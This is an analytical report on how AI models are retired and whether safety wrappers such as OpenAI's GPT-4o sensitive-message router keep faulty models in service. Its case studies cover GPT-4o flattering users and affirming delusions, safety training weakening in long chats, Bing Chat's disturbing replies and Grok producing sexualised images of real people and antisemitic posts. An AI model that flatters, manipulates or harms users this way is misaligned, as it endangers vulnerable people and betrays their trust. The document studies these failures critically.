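Most traffic on OpenRouter moves early, but many small applications do not. *When the Model Retires* estimates that 82% of moves came after the shutdown date. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that replaced a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It matched 5,139 changes to official retirement announcements, and 3,933 of these concerned shutdowns that had already happened. Two people then checked a sample of 300. Only 62% of the matched changes were real migrations, so the study adjusted its estimates.

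The median move came 39 days after the shutdown. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of moves came late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic shutdowns, doubling the notice period was associated with roughly 60 to 65% lower odds of moving late.

That pattern rests on only 13 shutdowns, and some don't fit. One OpenAI preview model had 183 days' notice, but 97% of moves came late. The Assistants API is also a programming interface, not a model, and customers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which may have encouraged them to plan. Longer notice probably helps, but this study can't show how much.

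Migrating after a model's shutdown does not always mean that something broke. Of the real migrations made after a shutdown, 40% repaired a product that had been working, while 45% were planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no failure. Some of these applications may not have been in active use.

The 82% is compatible with OpenRouter's figures, in which a model loses nearly all of its market share before the developer gives notice, because the two studies count different things. OpenRouter's figures give most weight to the heaviest customers, who gain the most from switching. The GitHub study counts a hobby project and a busy service equally. It also excluded changes made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement, so it missed the customers who left early. Heavy users probably move on within months, while many small applications stay until the model is shut down.

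For those applications, a sudden withdrawal can itself cause harm. In about 8% of the real migrations, the application had failed silently, continuing to run without any warning that the model was gone. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The same kind of failure would be harmful in a medical or legal tool. A developer that finds a fault in an old model therefore has a fair reason to keep it in service behind a safety wrapper for a few months while customers move. It has less reason to expect the remaining customers to leave without a firm withdrawal date.

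### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can only switch off a model that runs on computers it controls. Some companies, including Meta, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Meta could stop offering its Llama 2 model for download, but existing copies would still work. Nor could it impose a new wrapper on those copies, because whoever runs the weights decides which safeguards to add. Customers often rent open-weight models from a hosting company, which decides for itself when to stop offering them.

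There is some evidence that researchers keep using such models. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to March 2026. Among the 50 models mentioned most often, open-weight models accounted for about 12% of mentions. Llama 2, from 2023, appeared in 133 papers and its successor, Llama 3, in 153.

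This is fairly weak evidence about current use. The totals combine several years, a paper may appear long after the experiment, and a published experiment doesn't mean that a hospital uses the model on patients. But the evidence does show that researchers use these models in work that other people may later want to repeat, and that no retirement date will stop them from doing so.

This permanence is an advantage for science. Wolfrath and colleagues found that 42% of all mentions were of models that had been retired before the paper mentioning them appeared or were due to be retired within two years of it, which makes the results hard to check. They recommend open-weight models for work that must stay repeatable over a long period. Their study also shows that an older closed model can be useful. They used an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to read the abstracts, a narrow task on which they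 could check its accuracy, and replacing it merely because of its age would have gained them little.

### What short service lives say about faults

Closed models stay in service for a median of 16 months, and even the GPT-4 snapshot lasted only 40 months. This is strong evidence that wrappers don't routinely keep closed models in service for decades. If wrappers do delay retirement, the delay for a typical closed model is probably months.

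Harmful answers can still add up over those months. A model that answers ten million requests a day, and gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000, would give nearly half a million harmful answers over 16 months. A wrapper that stopped 80% of them would leave almost 100,000.

Regular turnover also affects when a faulty model is worth replacing early. In the earlier worked example, replacing the wrapped model took ten months to produce a net benefit. If that model were due to retire at 16 months, replacing it early would be worthwhile only if the fault was discovered in its first six months. After that, keeping the wrapper until the scheduled retirement would be better for everyone taken together. This assumes that the developer keeps to the schedule and that the next model does not have the same fault.

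The schedules show very little about how developers respond to faults. Faults emerge at irregular times, so a developer that withdrew models because of them would probably do so at irregular ages. Many models instead seem to be retired at fixed ages, such as the 12 months that each Gemini 1.5 snapshot lasted or the 18 months that Microsoft sets at launch. The retirement dates could be the same whether developers correct every serious fault in the next model or ignore faults and replace models to keep up with competitors. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare each model's service life with a record of its known faults, which the schedules don't include.

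A fault can also last longer than any one snapshot. Zhang and colleagues note that developers release several versions from one pretrained base, the product of the first and largest stage of training. If the fault comes from that base or from reused data, each new version may inherit it. The poor judgement in biology that Anthropic reported in Mythos 5.2 had also appeared in earlier models. Users might then meet the same fault for years, even if the developer retires every snapshot on time.

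## Did safeguards prolong the life of GPT-4o?

Safeguards probably didn't keep GPT-4o in service much longer. It was ChatGPT's default model for over a year, and it had a fault that researchers call sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when that was bad for them. OpenAI tried to withdraw it in August 2025 but brought it back within days because users protested. The company added a router for sensitive conversations only after that. The router may have made the model easier to defend, but it can account for at most about five months of extra service in ChatGPT.

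### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. It was the default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), but its weights changed several times during that period. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year, each involving further training.

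Several reward signals score the model's answers during this training. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

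OpenAI's checks did not stop the update from launching. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

The results were easy to see. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth.

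OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This safety wrapper was therefore the main remedy for only a day or two, and it didn't delay the rollback. The previous version was ready to use, and users were posting the update's ridiculous answers on social media, so OpenAI had good reason to restore it. A system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with one that had unintended effects.

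The rollback left a milder form of the problem in place. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima, OpenAI went back to a March version that was still sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human could and was revealing the universe's secrets to them. These emails came before the April update, so undoing it could not have removed their cause.

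OpenAI had similar evidence from a study in which its safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this doesn't establish that heavy use caused them. The researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea went no further until months later, when reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

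So in spring 2025 OpenAI fixed the embarrassing fault within days but was slow to add even a simple wrapper for the less obvious one. This fits the earlier argument about visible and hidden harm, except that no wrapper hid the harm here, since OpenAI had the warnings and gave them too little weight.

### Withdrawal and return

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. It presented this as technical progress, so the removal may have been an ordinary replacement rather than a response to harm. But the press was already reporting on users with delusions, and OpenAI also said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in reducing unhealthy emotional reliance.

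People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model, GPT-5, was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The withdrawal was still partial, because free users lost GPT-4o and GPT-5 became the default for paying subscribers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its sudden loss a huge blow to business. Lai also found that posts with the strongest language about losing a choice were linked with protests about users' rights. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under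 a protest hashtag are not typical users.

Other studies found similar complaints. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English. One Japanese user said they had cried all morning, and an English-speaking user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes people who had used GPT-4o as a substitute therapist and found its successors "cold" and "robotic".

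Some critics took the protest itself as a sign of the model's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one of them, Terre, argued the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. In the earlier formula, sycophancy would raise $C$, the cost of replacing the model, by making users more attached. A fault could plausibly prolong a model's service this way without any wrapper. Sycophancy doesn't explain every objection, though, since people also dislike losing a tool they have built their work around.

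### How the router worked

Later in August, the parents of a teenager named Adam sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their son's conversations, six times as often as he had. Ars Technica's report on the case, which aggregoctt reposted as *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, also quotes OpenAI's admission that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many messages.

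The following week, on September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The switch would happen whichever model the user had chosen, so it would cover GPT-4o without OpenAI withdrawing it. OpenAI reported that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

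By September 27 the company was testing the router in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. If a subscriber using GPT-4o sent a message that touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, the system might have a reasoning model or GPT-5 answer it. The switch was temporary, so GPT-4o could answer the next message. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, whereas Anthropic's router for Fable 5 notified them without being asked.

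A router like this is more reliable at catching at least one sensitive message in a conversation than at catching all of them. If a hypothetical router caught 90% of sensitive messages, each independently, and a conversation contained 20 of them, it would almost certainly catch at least one, which might be enough to put someone in touch with help. But the chance of catching all 20 would be only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and GPT-4o would answer two on average. In practice the misses would probably cluster, because someone whose way of writing escapes the detector once is likely to escape it again.

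The router could in principle help with the weakening of safeguards in long conversations that OpenAI had described, because a separate component decides when to switch to the second model. But the second model might have to read the same long conversation before it answered, and its own safeguards might weaken too. OpenAI's two announcements included no figures on how many messages the router caught or missed.

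Sycophancy is also hard to recognise from a user's message. A classifier may flag a message from someone in despair but miss one from someone who is delighted to believe they are a divine messenger. One user in Georgetown Law's account reported that GPT-4o began insisting they were a divine messenger after an hour of conversation. The router may have caught some of these cases, since Turley's description of "sensitive and emotional topics" was broader than acute distress.

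A practical question can be dangerous without sounding emotional. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. The suit may well concern a later model than GPT-4o, but a router that looks for distress could miss the same request whichever model the user had chosen.

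OpenAI later worked on addressing harm that builds up slowly. In May 2026, three months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates that look for "subtle or evolving cues" of risk. The September router could also consider the conversation's context, but OpenAI evidently thought it could do better.

### A promise to keep the model, and more lawsuits

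In late October 2025, Altman took questions on a livestream, and GPT-4o was the most common topic. Many of the questions came from users who feared that the new mental-health safeguards would take the model away. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Altman answered that some users loved the model and that it had harmed others. He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

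This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI knowingly kept a harmful model in service, but it is weaker evidence that it did so because of the router. In the *Journal*'s account, Altman talked about how much people liked GPT-4o and hoped to build models they would like more, but did not mention the router as a reason for keeping it.

On November 6, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which summarized an Associated Press story. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. Shortly before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, a California judge agreed to consolidate 13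 suits involving suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing.

These are still allegations, and even a large number of them would not show how dangerous GPT-4o was compared with other models. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, told the *Journal* that most of the 300 cases of delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the world's most popular chatbot for 15 months, so it would probably account for many of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals.

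Lawsuits continued after the model left ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints from October 13 and 14, 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. Four new private suits are likely to join many earlier ones in a coordinated California proceeding. The complaints extend well beyond GPT-4o to issues such as children's data and AI agents that act against users' wishes.

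The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They treat several of its safety measures as a façade, and some object in their complaints that its guardrails are easy to bypass. If courts accept this argument, a developer that advertises a weak wrapper could face legal liability. That would give developers a reason to replace a faulty model instead of relying on safeguards they can't vouch for.

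### Why OpenAI withdrew it

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Its stated reasons were that later models had the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports that Altman had promised ample notice. Subscribers got 15 days' notice, although business and education customers could use the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

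The 0.1% figure could still amount to hundreds of thousands of people a day, as the *Journal* notes. These users had to pay at least $20 a month and pick GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. If the figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of that total had no access to the model. For example, if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. OpenAI's own restrictions therefore helped produce the low usage that it later gave as a reason for retiring the model.

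People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that GPT-4o's potential for harm was also part of the reason OpenAI withdrew it. They said that, in internal meetings, OpenAI officials described that potential as difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. The sources are anonymous, but their claim is specific and fits what Altman had said in public.

Both accounts could easily be true. Low usage made withdrawal easier, since fewer customers would be upset, and the difficulty of containing the harm gave OpenAI more reason to withdraw the model. If the *Journal*'s account is right, the safeguards' weakness helped end the model's service. The plaintiffs' lawyers credit their lawsuits for the withdrawal. The suits probably added pressure, though the lawyers have an obvious interest in saying so.

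### The people who wanted it to stay

Some users say GPT-4o helped them a great deal. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said it had made her more confident and warned that its removal might lead to suicides. Nobody can tell from such accounts whether another model would have helped as much, and it is equally uncertain whether another model would have avoided a particular death.

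In a broader study of the movement, Wu collected 61,846 original #Keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with it, and 28% argued that no other model could adequately replace it. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of the people still using the model. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to classify the posts, and has so far checked only the classification of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

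Many of these users also objected to the safeguards. In 21% of the posts with a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to how the model behaved, made mainly through routing, system settings and safety restrictions. Nairametrics quotes a subscriber who said that only GPT-4o flagged them for discussing Airbnb. One complaint is weak evidence of how OpenAI configured its safeguards, but a router that often replaces the model people have chosen gives them less reason to keep paying for it, and may have led some to cancel before February.

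The users' evidence is also relevant to whether GPT-4o was overdue for replacement. Étienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, thinks it was. GPT-5 was available from August 2025, but many users did not think it provided the same benefit, and some found switching painful. OpenAI used the next six months to make its newer models warmer. That is a respectable reason to delay, but it better justifies keeping GPT-4o available to people who had come to rely on it than offering it to any adult willing to pay.

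### The versions that developers could still buy

After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept selling some versions of it to software developers, who use it in their own products. On February 17, 2026, four days after that retirement, OpenAI withdrew the version that tracked the one in ChatGPT and never sold a dated snapshot of it, according to Wu. The snapshots that stayed on sale all dated from 2024, before the April 2025 update.

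OpenAI shut down the oldest GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, on October 23, 2026. The August and November 2024 snapshots are due to follow on January 14, 2027, 32 months after GPT-4o's first release. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on October 14, giving half its usual notice and no reason. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out the shorter notice, and a customer on OpenAI's developer forum complained about the lack of "required notice".

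A safety or compliance concern would have justified the short notice. Eight states sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, but a connection seems unlikely. The notice also covers GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, lists the same successor for all of them, and keeps them running for another three months. OpenAI therefore seems to have been retiring an old generation of models rather than responding to an emergency. It may instead have justified the short notice by classing the models as specialised variants, but that would be an odd description of its former flagship.

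These snapshots are useful for judging the router because GPT-4o stayed on sale to developers for 11 months after it left ChatGPT, apparently without the router. OpenAI had introduced the router as part of ChatGPT, and developers add their own safeguards to the models they buy. The comparison is imperfect, because business uses such as summarising invoices are unlikely to encourage delusions. It does show that OpenAI was willing to keep serving GPT-4o without the router where customers wanted the model and the harm was less visible.

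### How much time did the router buy?

| Period | Days | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Router for sensitive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 to August 7, 2025 | 451 | Default model | None |
| August 7 to September 27, 2025 | 51 | Removed, then restored for paying users | Announced September 2 |
| September 27, 2025 to February 13, 2026 | 139 | Available to paying users | In testing, then in use |

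The router can't explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o, because the company announced the router only weeks later. OpenAI might already have been planning it in August, but the company said it restored the model because subscribers wanted more time and preferred its style. If the router prolonged the model's life in ChatGPT at all, it was by at most 139 days, or 164 counting from the router's announcement.

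There is a reasonable case that OpenAI's safety router prolonged GPT-4o's life. By September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death and had many subscribers who would be furious if it removed GPT-4o again. The router let the company respond to the lawsuit without removing the model again. In October, Altman admitted that the model had harmed people and promised to keep it, which would have been awkward if OpenAI had done nothing to reduce the harm.

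The case that safeguards did not prolong GPT-4o's life is somewhat stronger. User protest was enough to reverse the August removal when there was no router, and the same users were still demanding the model in October. On November 6, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, in a post that Wu reproduces. One person's post is not company policy, but it suggests that the router had not ended the pressure to retire the model.

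Even if the router did delay retirement, it might have reduced harm overall. Take the extra harm that GPT-4o would have done over those 139 days, compared with its successor, if OpenAI had kept it without a router. Let $f$ be the fraction of that extra harm that the router stopped, and $q$ the probability that OpenAI would have withdrawn the model at once if it had no router. With the router, a fraction $1-f$ of the harm remains. Without it, the expected fraction is $1-q$. So the router was worth having if

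$$f > q.$$

This example assumes that GPT-4o would have caused 100 units of extra harm if it had stayed in service without the router, and that there was a 20% chance OpenAI would have withdrawn it in that case. If the router stopped half the extra harm, it reduced the expected harm from 80 units to 50. If it stopped only a tenth, it raised the expected harm from 80 units to 90. Counting the distress of users who would have lost the model sooner would favour the router a little more.

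The August reversal suggests that $q$ was fairly low, although each new lawsuit would have raised it. $f$ is much harder to guess, because much of the alleged harm built up over long conversations in which a user might never have sounded distressed. OpenAI could estimate it by running a sample of messages, including ones the router missed and ones it diverted, through both models. Its internal records might also show whether anyone argued for keeping GPT-4o because the router was in place, and the California lawsuits may eventually make those records public.

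## What happened to other AI systems that were patched instead of withdrawn?

In the best-known cases, how long a patch lasted seems to have depended more on how much it hurt the company than on how bad the fault was. Google blocked a label in its photo app after an incident in 2015 and was still blocking it in 2023, while Microsoft began loosening a limit on its chatbot within five days. Neither case shows a company keeping a bad model because a patch had made it tolerable. The image tools of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, are a closer example, but regulators have yet to rule on them.

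### The label that Google blocked

Google Photos automatically labels pictures so people can search them. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer of Haitian descent, found the app had grouped photos of him and a Black friend under "Gorillas". According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, a senior Google employee replied to his tweet about two hours later and asked to examine his account to find the cause.

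In a 2023 article archived by the AI Incident Database, two former Google employees blamed the training data, which had too few photos of Black people. Collecting more photos and retraining would have addressed that cause. Google may have done so, but the remedy it publicly confirmed was blocking the word "gorilla" in searches and image tags. It also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

The block dealt only with the most offensive mistake. When WIRED tested the app in 2018, a search for "African american" found only a picture of grazing antelope. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of people of any race.

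The latest published test seems to be in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The newspaper loaded 44 images of people, animals and objects into Google Photos. The app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm."

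Google has since added a search based on its Gemini models. In March 2026 it promised users an easy way to switch back to the older search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). The block may therefore still apply in one kind of search but not the other.

The tests show that the block lasted eight years, but not that it kept the same flawed model in service for that long. Image recognition improved greatly between 2015 and 2023, and Google has probably replaced the underlying model more than once. While the block is on, outsiders can't tell whether the current model would still make the mistake.

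Google could test privately whether it has fixed the mistake, but a convincing test would have to be very large. To be 95% confident that the mistake affected fewer than one in a million photos of Black people, it would need about three million such photos without a single error, since $0.999999^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.05$. Keeping the block can be sensible even after a good repair, because few users need to search for gorillas. But the block also gives the company less reason to check whether the same gap in the training data causes other mistakes.

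### Bing Chat's short conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, with a selected group of users, some of whom reported odd and even disturbing replies. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits* reports that Microsoft responded by limiting users to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. Microsoft said that long sessions tended to "confuse the underlying chat model", according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*.

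A chatbot normally uses the earlier part of a conversation to write each new reply. Starting a new session clears that text, including whatever had confused the model. The five-turn limit therefore worked without a classifier to recognise disturbing replies, which makes it a more dependable wrapper than the router OpenAI later used with GPT-4o. However, it could not prevent a bad reply in the first five turns.

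The limit also prevented users from having longer conversations. Five days later, Microsoft raised it to six turns a session and 60 a day and said it would soon allow 100 a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. It then allowed eight turns a session, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. Microsoft kept the service running and renamed it Copilot in November 2023.

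These increases don't show that Microsoft had repaired the model. Microsoft might have retrained it, added less obtrusive safeguards, or decided to accept occasional strange replies in exchange for longer conversations. Whatever the reason, Microsoft loosened a wrapper that inconvenienced users who had done nothing wrong, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5's biology blocks.

### Grok's image editing

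Grok is a chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give it a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly, it found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire" and 81% of these appeared to show women.

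X responded with several restrictions. It limited image creation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers and announced a geographic block on making such images where they are illegal (RPC, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*). By January 15, X had also told Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, that it had measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

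The first two restrictions have gaps. Charging for the tool reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but subscribers still can. A geographic block depends on the user's location, and the person in the photo may live elsewhere. The third restriction addresses the harm itself, so its value depends on how often it works.

Grok's safeguards did not work reliably. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when the user said that the person had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on Grok's platform. The June finding is weaker evidence about the safeguards, because a site can host old images after it has stopped making new ones, but it does show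 that a wrapper on new requests does not remove harmful images already on the platform.

Regulators have moved more slowly than X did. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, a week after it first contacted the company. It called X's measures a welcome development but kept investigating. On October 14 it announced that it had reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, and disclosed further restrictions on Grok. It also narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, because X had tightened its age checks for pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open. The UK's data protection regulator has a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

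The European Commission was also still investigating in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for making fake nude images took effect. The Commission has fined X €120 million, but that fine concerned matters such as the blue checkmarks on users' accounts (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support.

The Grok case fits the earlier argument about visible harm poorly, because the harm stayed in the news, journalists kept testing the safeguards, and two regulators were demanding information. Visible harm pressures a company only if it costs more than the feature earns. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

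The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their own risks. Vergnolle found that X's reports on its social network treated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item" on the grounds that X's controls were managing it. Such reasoning could keep a faulty system running, but the reports never mentioned Grok and predate the January patch, so they can't show that the patch had this effect.

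Retraining might not have solved the problem either. A model that can put a winter coat on someone in a photo can probably also remove one, so developers may need a filter however carefully they train the model. But Vergnolle mentions a claim that xAI trained the model on images of child abuse. If that were true, a filter would not be enough, because what the model learned from those images would remain in its weights.

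### When the instructions were at fault

Grok's other notorious failure doesn't belong with these cases. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code and instructions around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours. It removed the instructions, which had encouraged Grok to be blunt, to risk giving offence and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

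If xAI's explanation is right, the wrapper caused the problem and xAI fixed it by removing the wrapper. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when a system prompt may have made GPT-4o's flattery worse. But the model would still be partly at fault, because a well-trained model shouldn't praise Hitler when told to be blunt, and new instructions would leave that weakness in the weights. It would be useful to know how often Grok's successors produce such messages under the old instructions.

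### Systems that companies withdrew

Some companies withdrew their systems much faster, and *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) includes well-known examples in its collection of disputed systems. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages on Twitter in March 2016 after trolls set out to provoke it, and the company took it offline within about a day. Meta removed the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, within three days of its release in November 2022, although researchers could still get the model.

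According to a 2018 Reuters report, Amazon had realised by 2015 that a tool it was developing to score job applicants was marking down women. The tool had learned from past applications, most of which came from men, and it penalised CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers first tried to repair the tool by making it neutral towards particular terms, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

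Google handled a fault in Gemini differently from the one in its photo app. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from making any images of people, because Gemini was producing historically absurd ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi period. Google had tuned it to show a range of people without allowing enough for requests where that would be wrong. Google began restoring the feature about six months later, with a new image model.

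| System | Fault | First response | Did the weights change? | Service after the first response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | Labelled Black people as gorillas | Blocked the label | Not disclosed | At least eight years | Block still on in May 2023 |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Disturbing replies in long sessions | Limited session length | Not disclosed | Continued under a new name | Limit loosened in steps |
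| Grok image editing, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Restricted access and requests | Not disclosed | At least nine months | Investigations pending |
| Amazon's hiring tool, 2015 | Marked down women | Neutralised certain terms | Engineers edited the tool | One to two years, in development | Abandoned |
| Gemini images, 2024 | Historically false images of people | Paused images of people | Yes, a new image model | Feature off for six months | Feature restored |
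| Tay, 2016 | Offensive posts | Took it offline | No repair before withdrawal | None | Withdrawn within a day |
| Galactica, 2022 | Convincing but false scientific text | Removed the public demo | No repair before withdrawal | Researchers only | Demo withdrawn within three days |

The disruption that withdrawal would cause explains these differences better than the severity of the fault does. Grok's images were much more harmful than Gemini's soldiers, yet Google paused its whole feature while X at first restricted its own. Tay and the Galactica demonstration were days old, so almost nobody depended on them, and Amazon's tool was still in development. Gemini could lose one feature and remain useful.

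Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay at once but kept Bing Chat in service. Tay was an experiment, while Bing Chat was central to the company's effort to compete with Google in search, which probably made Microsoft keener to find a patch. But Bing Chat's problems were also easier to contain, because they arose mainly in long conversations, whereas strangers were deliberately provoking Tay in public.

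Amazon's hiring tool is the only one of the seven systems that a company repaired and then gave up. Its engineers were also the most doubtful about their repair, because they had removed the signs of bias they knew about but couldn't rule out others. Google had a similar reason for doubt in 2015, but it could switch off a single label and keep the rest of the product. Amazon couldn't do the same, since a hiring tool has to rank every candidate.

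### Two studies of abandoned systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns among automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They found 61 by asking experts for examples and searching news and government documents, then studied 12 in depth, with 23 interviews. The systems ranged from facial recognition to tools for detecting benefit fraud, and many were much simpler than a language model.

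Public bodies had put 31 of the 61 systems into use before cancelling them. Another nine ended after a pilot and three during development, and the other 18 cases were bans or suspensions that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Most cases had several causes. Officials' doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 cancellations, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19. Of the 31 systems that had been in use, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

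Some systems stayed in use for years after people had documented their faults. Australia's "robodebt" scheme sent thousands of incorrect demands to repay benefits and ran for nearly four years. Michigan spent two years using a fraud detection system whose false accusations drove some people into bankruptcy. Redden and colleagues found that reviews, press coverage and legal challenges had made the damage clear long before either system stopped.

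In these two cases, the governments shifted the work of correcting errors onto the people they accused, who had to prove that they owed nothing. Those people also couldn't switch to another provider, as ChatGPT's subscribers could. No clever wrapper was hiding the harm. A faulty system can stay in service without any technical safeguard if the people it harms put little pressure on its operator, so a long service life is poor evidence that a wrapper delayed the system's withdrawal.

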